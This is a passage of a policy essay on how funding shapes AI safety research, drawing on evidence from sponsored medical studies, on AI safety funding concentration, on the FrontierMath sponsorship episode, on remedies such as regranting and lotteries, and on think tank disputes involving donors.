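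An organisation that offers a rolling contract needs $1.5 million in reserve in case it gives notice, but it doesn't spend that money while the researcher stays. It pays her from ordinary income and the $60,000 a year that the reserve earns at a 4% return. A nonprofit that cannot raise $1.5 million per person could promise two years' notice and hold $600,000.

The salary discount might reduce these sums further. If $200,000 of the $300,000 is salary and a researcher accepts 25% less in return for security and the freedom to publish, the post costs $250,000 and the endowment falls to $6.25 million. An organisation should be careful about relying on this, because researchers with children, debts or no savings may be unable to accept the lower salary. Its protection would then go mainly to people who could already afford to lose a job.

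The other major cost is paying researchers who no longer do useful work. Suppose an organisation has ten researchers on rolling contracts, and one stops doing anything useful but does just enough to avoid dismissal for cause. The organisation would have to give notice and pay $1.5 million over the next five years, a tenth of what it spends on all ten. If she had tenure and 25 years to go until retirement, she would cost it $7.5 million. Judging by the professors' records, few people stop work completely, but a gradual decline like the economists' is quite likely and would be harder for an employer to prove.

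A five-year rolling contract limits that loss, and an organisation can limit it further by offering only a few at first. Large AI companies could afford far more of these contracts than most nonprofits, but exit pay would do less to deter them from dismissing people, because two years' salary is a serious expense for a nonprofit with ten employees and a negligible one for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

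## Evidence on how funders shape research

Secure contracts cost money, and AI safety nonprofits get most of their money from a few donors. A funder can influence research by choosing the questions, choosing the researchers, or shaping or suppressing the results. Researchers may also guess what a funder wants and adjust their work to suit (anticipation), even if the funder does nothing.

Suppose a foundation believes that AI could cause human extinction. It could invite proposals on how AI systems deceive people, but none on whether the risk of extinction is exaggerated. It could renew the grants of only those researchers who share its fears. It could ask a researcher to move a reassuring result in a draft report to an appendix. Even if it did none of these things, a grantee with a reassuring result might put it aside until the foundation renewed her grant. An AI company that wanted the public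 to feel safe could affect alarming results in the same ways.

A remedy for one way that funders influence research may not address the others. For example, a contract that stops a foundation from editing reports does not help an applicant it never funded.

### Results that suit the sponsor

The best evidence on how funders affect results comes from medicine, where reviewers can compare studies that a drug's manufacturer paid for with studies that it didn't. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh, combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

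Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.17 to 1.37 for efficacy and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make favourable findings on harms rarer or nearly three times as common. This uncertainty makes the review less useful for AI safety, which is mostly about harms.

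Careless methods don't seem to explain the bias. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But a company can run a careful trial and still choose a flattering comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. An AI company could likewise test its new safeguard rigorously against its old one without finding out whether a competitor's works better.

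The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than those of unsponsored studies did, with a ratio of 0.83. A reader who suspects a sponsor's influence should therefore spend more time on the results than on the conclusions.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper's odds ratio of 2.9 makes this difference sound larger than it is, since 92% is only about 1.15 times 80%. Companies may also be more willing to pay the whole cost of a trial when they already have good reason to expect success.

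*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports an exception. It pooled animal experiments on statins, a family of heart drugs, and found larger benefits in the independent experiments. Even so, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though that gap could be due to chance. One possible explanation for the smaller industry estimates is that a company wants accurate results from animals before spending far more on human trials. An AI company may similarly want accurate results from its private tests of a safeguard, but favourable results from the tests it makes public.

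Technology companies can also shape results through the choice of statistical test. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta published research on Facebook's benefits for well-being that accepted any result with less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Meta's joint studies with academics on the 2020 American election were stricter, because they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left Facebook. The probability of a chance result was 1.5% before correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers classed the effect as not significant, although it would have met the 10% threshold used in the well-being research.

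Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the election studies may simply have been better science. But a company that holds evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of benefit will make its product look better than it is, even if it reports every number accurately.

Suppression is the hardest part to study because outsiders can't count unreleased reports. Researchers know a great deal about tobacco companies only because American lawsuits led to the publication of more than 70 million pages of internal documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* used such documents to trace how the industry developed and presented research on second-hand smoke to support its lobbying. No comparable archive exists for AI companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Meta employees who gave the US Congress documents and alleged that the company had deleted evidence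 about risks to children. Meta has replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing any deleted material.

### Questions that draw attention elsewhere

A funder can shape research by choosing which questions get studied, even if it has no influence over the results. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 studies on this subject, covering industries including tobacco, food, drugs and mining. Nineteen of the studies showed that industry tends to prefer questions about things it can sell. Food companies, for example, usually fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

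Seven other studies in the review analysed internal company documents and found deliberate attempts to reshape whole fields. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes an example from the tobacco industry. The people who controlled grants at the industry's Council for Tobacco Research refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The council also funded plenty of good cancer research, which the companies then cited to juries as evidence of social responsibility.

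The food industry's record is less clear. In one sample of research projects funded by food companies, over 40% were about physical activity, while about 10% were about highly processed food. A company that sells soft drinks has a reason to prefer research on physical activity. But only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had published enough detail to be included, so the sample may not represent other companies. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared the topics of industry-funded and other nutrition studies and found no significant difference, although few of the studies disclosed any industry funding.

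This route could be important in AI safety even if every funder were scrupulous about results. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* relays an analysis from LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. According to that analysis, 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. Evaluations may well have deserved the money, but a researcher who thought they measured very little would have had about $9 million left to compete for, and might have had to convince a funder that had just spent $19 million on them.

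### People who agree already

Holman and Bruner used a model to show how a sponsor can change a field by supporting researchers who already hold views convenient to the sponsor. Counts of who receives money can show whether the conditions for this exist, but they can't prove that it is happening.

Abdalla and Abdalla made one of the first counts of AI academics' financial ties to large technology companies. They searched for grants and awards from 14 companies to computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from one of the companies. Including past jobs and support during graduate study raised the figure to 125 out of 148 (84%). By this broader measure, 32 of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics had ties to the companies.

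Those percentages leave out the 118 professors whose funding was unknown. Of all 267 professors, 77 (29%) were known to have received money. If all 118 had also received it, the share would be 73%. The four universities are also richer and better connected than most. These qualifications tend to get lost. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses the same data to illustrate that a "large majority" of computer science academics have had direct funding from the companies or worked for them, although the count established this for only 47% of the professors at these four universities.

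A much larger study found less industry funding because it used a narrower definition. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged funding from public or nonprofit bodies. The industry share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This share is a lower bound because many authors don't acknowledge all their funding, and the data end in 2022, just as the chatbot boom began.

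Both studies can be right, because a professor may have received a company award ten years ago but written her latest paper with a government grant. Whether the old award still matters depends on whether she hopes for another.

The most detailed recent count of industry ties is from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journal's competing-interest rules would cover. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of the 295.

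Most authors had no industry ties. The companies had worked with a small group for many years, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all years of industry funding and collaboration. These authors also tended to publish the most in leading journals. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves affect what spreads. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred researchers who blame users instead of products.

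One would also expect this pattern if experiments on users simply needed more help from a company. The most common tie was co-writing a paper with a company employee, which may show only that a researcher needed data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that funding redirected the field. However, their count probably misses a lot of funding. When they checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

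### Guessing what a funder wants

The evidence on anticipation is the weakest, because the funder makes no decision that anyone could examine. Suppose a researcher depends on a $500,000 grant and thinks publishing a result would cut her chance of renewal from 80% to 60%. By her estimate, publishing would cost her $100,000 in expected funding. If she is wrong, the funder may never learn that she withheld a result it would have welcomed.

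The evidence is limited and comes mainly from researchers' own accounts. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* reviews the opinions of alcohol researchers, some of whom describe the bias from industry money as subtle and pervasive, but it cautions that these are opinions, not findings. *The 'snowball effect'*, a paper on researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, notes that little research has examined the decision to seek such funding. In AI safety, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have described colleagues' fears that they would lose their funding over a critical paper.

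One could test whether researchers anticipate a funder's wishes by asking them to choose between several projects, after telling a random half which foundation would judge the applications. They would be doing so if the half who knew avoided projects that might contradict the foundation's public positions more often than the other half did. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI safety researchers.

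### Where AI safety's money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the most complete recent figures for donors to AI safety. Manifund, itself a small funder, warns that many of the figures are best guesses. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The shares in this table are calculated from Manifund's figures, as of 1 November 2026.

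| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
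| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

A common way to measure funding concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, so four funders with 25% each give a result of 4. For AI safety, the result is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The field has more than a dozen funders, but its funding is about as concentrated as if it had two or three of equal size.

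These results are rough. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If $400 million of it went to risks other than AI, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding would fall from 54% to 41%. For 2025, it reports committing $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, which would make its share 69% instead of 72%. Its public database also leaves out some large grants, such as $160 million to the organisation Resolution in 2026. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises other donors, has changed between versions of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The July 2026 version doubled Longview's growth in the first half of the year, which implies about $350 million, while the November version forecasts $200 million.

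Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and funds that are counted separately can share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, provided $29 million of the $63 million. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving has turned down can still apply to SFF, where different people will judge her work, but nearly half of the money now comes from the same donor.

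The table also makes applying for funding look easier than it is. The six funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving invites proposals on certain subjects but usually finds its grantees through its own research, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore often has to wait for a funder to notice her, and this is more likely if she already knows people there.

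Funders also pay attention to what grantees say outside their research. In October 2026, SFF withdrew the unpaid part of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A donor may reasonably refuse to be associated with some statements. But other grantees now know that they can lose unpaid funding over a remark made after a grant is announced, and some may become cautious about remarks that SFF would have tolerated.

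### Company shares, company budgets and public money

Several donors have had a financial interest in the companies their grantees study. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its money accounts for much of the apparent fall in funding concentration in 2026, but it has no application process for AI safety work. By November, it had not published a list of the grants it said in June it was finalising. Without its $250 million, the equivalent number of equal funders in 2026 would be 2.4 instead of 3.0. The lower figure may be more relevant to someone whose work criticises OpenAI.

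Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. An investor in an AI company may sincerely want strict research on its risks, and both men have given large sums for such research. But a finding that the company should stop its work would threaten the value of the investment. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would by default donate their equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes the hope of profit from those investments, though the funders may still feel loyal to companies they chose to support. Astralis goes further and takes no money from large AI companies or their employees.

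These figures exclude the budgets of government institutes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which they rarely publish. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an earlier estimate, left out the same spending. If companies and governments had spent a hypothetical $500 million more in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would have been 38% instead of 72%. That extra money would do little for a sceptic outside the companies, because she can't use a company's safety budget unless it hires her. Governments fund some outside research, but their programmes aren't always financially separate from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

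### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI systems could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

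Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. A contractor for Epoch complained publicly in January 2025 that contributors might have refused to help if they had known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt the score.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check the results. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems to develop o3.

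In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the result did not prove that OpenAI had cheated. There is also no evidence that OpenAI tampered with the problems or with Epoch's findings. But the contract, which Epoch had signed, kept contributors and readers from learning a fact they needed. A staff member who thought this was wrong would have had to break the contract to tell them.

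### Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller causes within Open Philanthropy's grantmaking areas. It did not publish a full list, but people whose work lost support said the causes included the possible sentience of AI systems, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and parts of the rationalist community. Many AI safety researchers come from that community, a movement interested in better reasoning.

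Tuna and Moskovitz said they wanted to concentrate on fewer subjects. In online discussions, Moskovitz added that a controversial grant used up his time, attention and reputation as well as his money, and that he hoped other donors would take on more of the burden. He declined to discuss individual decisions in detail, partly because critics would use the details to attack him. These reasons are understandable, since nobody has a right to another person's money and a donor who must defend every grant in public may make fewer of them.

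Critics thought the cuts would harm more than the causes on the list. One was Oliver Habryka, whose organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and lost its Open Philanthropy funding. He argued that concern for reputation was driving the cuts, and that other organisations would start to avoid subjects and people that might embarrass the donors. If he was right, a vague list made this worse, because grantees had to guess what it covered.

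The withdrawal also limits what expert grantmakers can promise. Open Philanthropy's staff could judge a project excellent and still be unable to fund it, because the money belonged to somebody else. A researcher could therefore lose her grant for reasons unrelated to her work.

Other donors replaced some of the support. Macroscopic now lists AI welfare among its main interests, and Longview has run a private fund for research on digital minds. Moskovitz has become less restrictive, or at least more willing to let others choose what to fund. According to Manifund, he helps fund Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka announced in July 2026.

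### The case for a few expert funders

A large funder can afford specialists. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for about every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time staff member and expects to give $40 million. Dividing Coefficient Giving's money among 20 such funds would produce more independent decisions, but each decision would probably get less thought. Applicants would also spend more time filling in forms.

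Specialists may also be better at recognising good unconventional ideas. An inexperienced donor is likely to rely on a researcher's reputation, which favours people with conventional opinions. A funder may legitimately refuse work it thinks is poor. For example, a proposal to show that AI risk is exaggerated might misunderstand how current models work, or one to show that catastrophe is certain might rest on a single bad analogy.

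The sponsorship studies also apply less directly to a foundation such as Coefficient Giving, which has no product to sell, than to a company. Any bias it has more likely comes from a belief that AI is dangerous or a wish to think that its past grants were worthwhile. No study appears to have compared the conclusions of AI safety papers by funder, so it would be wrong to assume that the 1.27 figure for drug trials holds for them.

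An expert funder could test its own impartiality fairly cheaply. It could ask outsiders to write pairs of proposals with the same methods, budget and quality, which differ in whether the applicant expects to find that a risk is larger or smaller than most people think. Different staff would score the two versions without knowing about the test. If the scores for the two versions differed much over 50 pairs, the funder would know that its experts were judging the expected conclusion as well as the quality of the work.

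### What each remedy costs and which route it blocks

An organisation could limit each donor to, say, 40% of its budget, so that no donor could close it alone. This would weaken funders' power to choose people and questions, and give researchers less reason to anticipate funders' wishes. But a strict cap would be very expensive at present. The other funders in the table gave $157 million in 2025, so to stay within 40% of the total, Coefficient Giving could have given only $105 million, which is $304 million less than it did. Phasing in the cap over several years would be more realistic, and funders that share a donor should count as one.

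**Endowment.** Like the holder of an endowed post, an endowed organisation no longer has to please its donor when it chooses questions or staff, although the donor still decides whom to endow. Endowments are expensive. At the same 4% spending rate, even the $409 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 would provide only about $16 million a year. An endowment also protects an organisation whose work has become useless. Endowment probably makes most sense for a few institutions whose independence matters more than their size, such as those that evaluate AI companies.

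**Regranting** means that a funder gives other people budgets and lets them choose the grants. SFF has around 40 "Speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to distribute. An applicant needs to convince only one of the 40 instead of a committee, which helps if the 40 disagree with each other. If each independently had a 5% chance of supporting an unusual project, the project would have an 87% chance of finding at least one supporter, compared with 5% if they all thought alike. Regranted projects receive somewhat less scrutiny, and the original funder still chooses the regrantors and can decline to reappoint them.

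In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the proposals they consider unsound, then draw the winners at random from the rest. The British Academy has used this method for small research grants. Suppose 60 sound proposals compete for 20 grants, and 12 of the 60 are unorthodox. Reviewers who ranked them might fund only one of the 12, while a lottery would fund four on average. A lottery would also reject two thirds of the best proposals on average, so a funder might award five grants on merit and draw the other 15. A lottery limits a funder's choice of people and gives applicants less reason to flatter the funder, but reviewers can still reject a proposal as unsound because they dislike it.

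Contracts that bar funders from reviewing findings stop them from shaping or suppressing results, and cost almost nothing to write. The funder could still have two weeks to identify dangerous or confidential information, with no right to request other changes or delay payment. The main drawback is that some companies will refuse access on these terms. An evaluator may then have to choose between reporting freely on public information and accepting restrictions to get better evidence. A contract also can't force anyone to renew a grant after an embarrassing report.

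**Disclosure** takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves, but it doesn't by itself block any route of funder influence. It also depends on honest and complete declarations, which the social media study suggests are uncommon. Disclosure should cover what the funder did as well as what it paid, including whether it chose the question, saw a draft or had access to the data. A funder should never be able to forbid disclosure, as OpenAI's contract with Epoch did for a time. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough and favour cutting most financial ties between companies and the academics who study them. Cutting those ties would block more routes of influence, but some research is impossible without a company's data or models.

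A funder could set aside 5% of its budget for people who think its main assumptions are wrong. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, this would have been about $20 million, enough for nearly 70 research posts at $300,000 each. These grants would directly counter the funder's choice of questions and people, and would show other grantees that criticism doesn't end careers. However, some applicants would exaggerate their disagreement to get a grant. An outside panel should choose the recipients, because a funder that picks its own critics will be tempted to pick mild ones. The panel should include both people who think the funder is too worried about AI and people who think it isn't worried enough, since either group alone would probably overlook good criticism from the other.

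## Think tank disputes between scholars, donors and directors

Think tanks, which are research institutes that try to influence government policy, have had rules against donor interference for years, and their public disputes show how well some of those rules work. Their scholars rarely have tenure, much of their money comes from donors, and their directors want politicians to listen, so they have a lot in common with AI safety nonprofits.

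### One voice or many

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute in Washington, states in *Why We Speak with One Voice* that its employees "always publicly advocate for a single, unified position". Policy teams debate in private until they agree on a recommendation, and then everyone promotes it. Heritage's two main reasons are that its researchers, press officers and government relations staff can all campaign for the same thing at once, and that its supporters "can have confidence that their investments are well-placed".

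Brookings, a Washington institute, takes no institutional positions. Each publication gives only its authors' conclusions, and scholars "retain final authority and responsibility for their work". The Center for Global Development's *Policy on Research Independence* (2023) also rules out institutional positions, and lets employees support particular bills as individuals. But the centre, not the scholar, makes the final decision on research topics and the contents of reports. A scholar there who fell out with her managers over a report would therefore have a weaker case under the written policies than one at Brookings.

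Suppose a nonprofit campaigns for the government to license large AI models, and one of its analysts concludes that licences would do more harm than good. Under a one-voice rule, she can argue her case at internal meetings, but if she loses, she must promote licensing or keep quiet. Under the Brookings rule, she can publish her paper alongside a colleague's paper supporting licensing. The one-voice rule is at least transparent, since readers know they are getting the organisation's line and applicants know what they are agreeing to.

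Applicants can't know what a think tank's line will be in five years, though. In 2022 Heritage opposed a large package of aid for Ukraine. Luke Coffey, a foreign policy specialist there, told The Dispatch that this contradicted everything he had written on the subject for years, and that he couldn't be truthful and stay. A scholar at Brookings would not have faced that choice, because a change in her colleagues' views would not have changed what she was allowed to say.

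Both designs can suit an honest organisation, depending on its purpose. An employee quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Project 2025* said that Heritage does research "to build a case". The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another conservative think tank, once held back its recommendations until several days after Congress had voted, to avoid affecting the result. A nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development is more like Heritage. One that tests AI models for dangerous abilities needs readers to trust that its staff would publish whatever they found, which is hard to do if the staff must all agree.

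Brookings and the Center for Global Development also refuse money from donors who want to influence findings. The centre tells researchers who feel improper pressure from a donor to report it to a member of the management team. This should work when the donor contacts the researcher directly. But if the donor calls the director, who then presses the researcher, she has to complain to the management team about its own director. A Brookings scholar could not easily enforce the institute's published rules in court either, because they end with a statement that they create no "legal or contractual rights or duties".

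### Barry Lynn and New America, 2017

Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a programme on monopolies at the New America think tank. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Lynn's team published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. Within days Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, told Lynn that he and his programme would have to leave. She dismissed him two months later, on the day The New York Times published his account.

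According to Lynn, Schmidt complained to Slaughter about the statement, and Slaughter told Lynn that Google's reaction was the reason for the split. Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for Lynn's removal "absolutely false". She blamed his repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". Google told Fortune (2017) that it respected the personnel decisions of the groups it supported and would continue to fund New America. A New America editor said no funder had ever suggested withdrawing money over Open Markets, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After Think Tank Turmoil, Experts Weigh In on How to Curtail Influence*.

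Emails from 2016 show that Slaughter had worried about Google's reaction to Lynn's work before. When Lynn was organising a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would criticise corporate concentration, Slaughter told him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and urged him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". Lynn replied that he had told his colleagues about the event and that his team didn't normally warn companies about its events or articles. He had also steered Warren's speech away from New America's own annual conference to spare the institute discomfort. The emails also mention that a Google employee had asked to be alerted to such things. They do not show that Google asked New America to cancel the conference or remove Lynn, but they make it hard to believe that Google's money didn't influence Slaughter's thinking.

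New America's finances help to explain how a dispute over a donor could become a complaint about collegiality. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that programme directors raised their own money and paid part of it to the centre. If Lynn annoyed a donor, other programmes might lose funding, so their staff had a real grievance against him even if they agreed with what he wrote. In her email ending the relationship, Slaughter accused him of violating norms on "notice and cooperation" between programmes. She could sincerely call this a failure of collegiality, although the harm to his colleagues would have come from a donor's dislike of his opinions.

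After the dispute, Slaughter told staff that courtesy required giving donors "a heads-up" about really bad news. She later told Cohen that there had never been a rule about this, and New America decided not to adopt one. Lynn therefore most likely left because of a director's judgement about what a donor would tolerate, and Google may not have needed to ask for his removal.

### Robert Litan and Brookings, 2015

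The outside pressure on Brookings came from Senator Elizabeth Warren. The economist Robert Litan held an unpaid, part-time post there and also worked as a consultant. In July 2015 he told a Senate committee that a proposed rule for retirement advisers could harm savers. His evidence came from a study that the Capital Group, an investment company, had commissioned. The company paid his consulting firm $85,000, and Litan received $38,800 of it. He disclosed the company's support in his testimony and supplied the amounts when Warren asked for them.

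Warren (2015) wrote to Brookings on 28 September. She objected that the Capital Group had commented on the study's outline, although Litan had testified that he and his co-author were "solely responsible" for the analysis. She also objected to his use of the Brookings name. Litan resigned the next day, after a call from Brookings officials.

Earlier that year, Brookings had forbidden nonresident scholars to use their Brookings titles when testifying to Congress, and Litan broke this rule by including his in his written testimony. Brookings' president, Talbott (2015), wrote in a *Letter to The Wall Street Journal* that a month before testifying, Litan had co-signed a letter containing the rule. According to Talbott, the resignation had nothing to do with the substance of the testimony or with Warren's disagreement.

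Litan admitted the breach but told the Washington Examiner that he had not read the new rule. He said Brookings had raised the matter with him shortly after the hearing, and that he had apologised and thought it closed. After Warren's letter arrived, "the tone of our conversations changed completely", he said in The Hill's *Ousted Brookings economist lashes back at Warren*. A Brookings spokesman did not answer the Examiner's question about why the rule had become an issue only then.

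The breach explains why Brookings could remove Litan, but not the timing. Ten weeks passed between his testimony and his resignation, and the only known change in that period was a letter from a powerful senator. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Hypocrisy and Cowardice at Brookings*, argued that another Brookings economist, Martin Baily, had committed at least as serious a breach without losing his post. Kling acknowledges that Baily may have acted before Brookings introduced the rule, which weakens the comparison.

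Brookings' design had worked well up to that point, allowing two people connected with the institution to take opposite sides on the retirement rule without anyone having to leave. A week after Litan testified, Jane Dokko, of the Brookings-affiliated Hamilton Project, published a warning on the Brookings website about industry-funded research on the rule.

### David Frum and the American Enterprise Institute, 2010

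David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, earned $100,000 a year at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). On Sunday 21 March 2010, he wrote on his own website that the passage of President Obama's health care reform was a "Waterloo" for the Republican Party. The Wall Street Journal attacked him in an editorial on Tuesday. On Thursday he had lunch with AEI's president, Arthur Brooks, who asked him to continue without pay. Frum refused and left.

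Frum told Time that Brooks had insisted this had nothing to do with Frum's writing, but Frum suspected that donors were involved. In a later post, which LobeLog quotes, he wrote that Brooks had described donors as "much more specific about where they wanted their money to go".

Frum's colleagues blamed his work habits. Hot Air's *AEI insiders* (2010), a post on a conservative blog unsympathetic to Frum, quotes the AEI scholar Charles Murray as saying that donors never decided who worked there. Murray added that Frum had written only three posts for AEI's blog in a year and was "invisible" at the institute. Another fellow said that Brooks had long before asked Frum to come in more often if he wanted to keep his salary, and that Frum had more or less refused. Frum conceded that he was seldom in the office, but said he wrote 300,000 words a year for his own website and appeared constantly on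 television.

These accounts are more compatible than either side suggested. If donors were starting to pay for particular projects, AEI would have had less unrestricted money for Frum, who belonged to no project and mostly wrote elsewhere. Brooks could then have cut Frum's salary without any donor mentioning him. This would not explain why Brooks acted four days after the post, when waiting a few months would have looked much better.

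Spruiell (2010), in *If David Frum was Fired for Criticizing the GOP*, asked why AEI had kept Norman Ornstein, another critic of the Republicans. The question is fair, though an institute may tolerate one well-known critic and not a second. The economist Bruce Bartlett, a friend of Frum's, made a stronger accusation, that AEI had silenced its health experts, but a journalist found several articles they had published on the reform. Bartlett then admitted that he had gone too far, according to *What Frum's Firing Tells Us About Politics Today* (Harper's, 2010).

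### Control of Cato and Heritage

Two donors, the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch, tried to gain control of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato had shareholders, which is very unusual for a charity. The Kochs held shares alongside Cato's president, Ed Crane, and the economist William Niskanen. After Niskanen died in 2011, his widow kept his shares. The Kochs sued in early 2012, arguing that the shareholders' agreement required her to offer them for sale, which could have given the brothers a majority. Crane said they wanted to turn Cato into an arm of their political operation, while the Kochs said they were upholding an agreement and wanted Cato to remain independent. Julian Sanchez, a research fellow, published a resignation letter that would take effect if the Kochs won.

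The two sides settled that June. Cato abolished its shares, Crane retired, and John Allison, a former bank chief executive, replaced him. The dispute was about ownership and no scholar's paper had caused it, but scholars' freedom to publish depended on the outcome, because a new owner could have replaced the directors who protected them.

Cato had also lost two scholars in 2010, when its vice president for research, Brink Lindsey, and his co-author Will Wilkinson left at the same time. They were writing a book that combined libertarian and liberal ideas. In *The Purge at Cato*, Frum (2010) blamed Cato's enthusiasm for the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, for their departures. Frum had left AEI five months earlier, which may have made him quick to see their case as similar to his own.

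Heritage's troubles in late 2025 began when broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, publicly defended Carlson. In *When think tanks lose their way*, Hood (2026) calls this a disastrous decision. A group of staff, many from the legal and economics departments, left for a think tank founded by former vice president Mike Pence. Roberts responded that some of them had been used to getting their own way and that he was glad they had gone.

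The dispute was about a director's political judgement and who should define Heritage's mission, not about a research finding. The one-voice rule probably made it worse. A Brookings scholar can criticise a foolish remark by the institution's president or ignore it, because the president doesn't speak for her. Heritage staff are supposed to share one public position, so their president's remarks are much harder to disown.

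### What the record of quarrels leaves out

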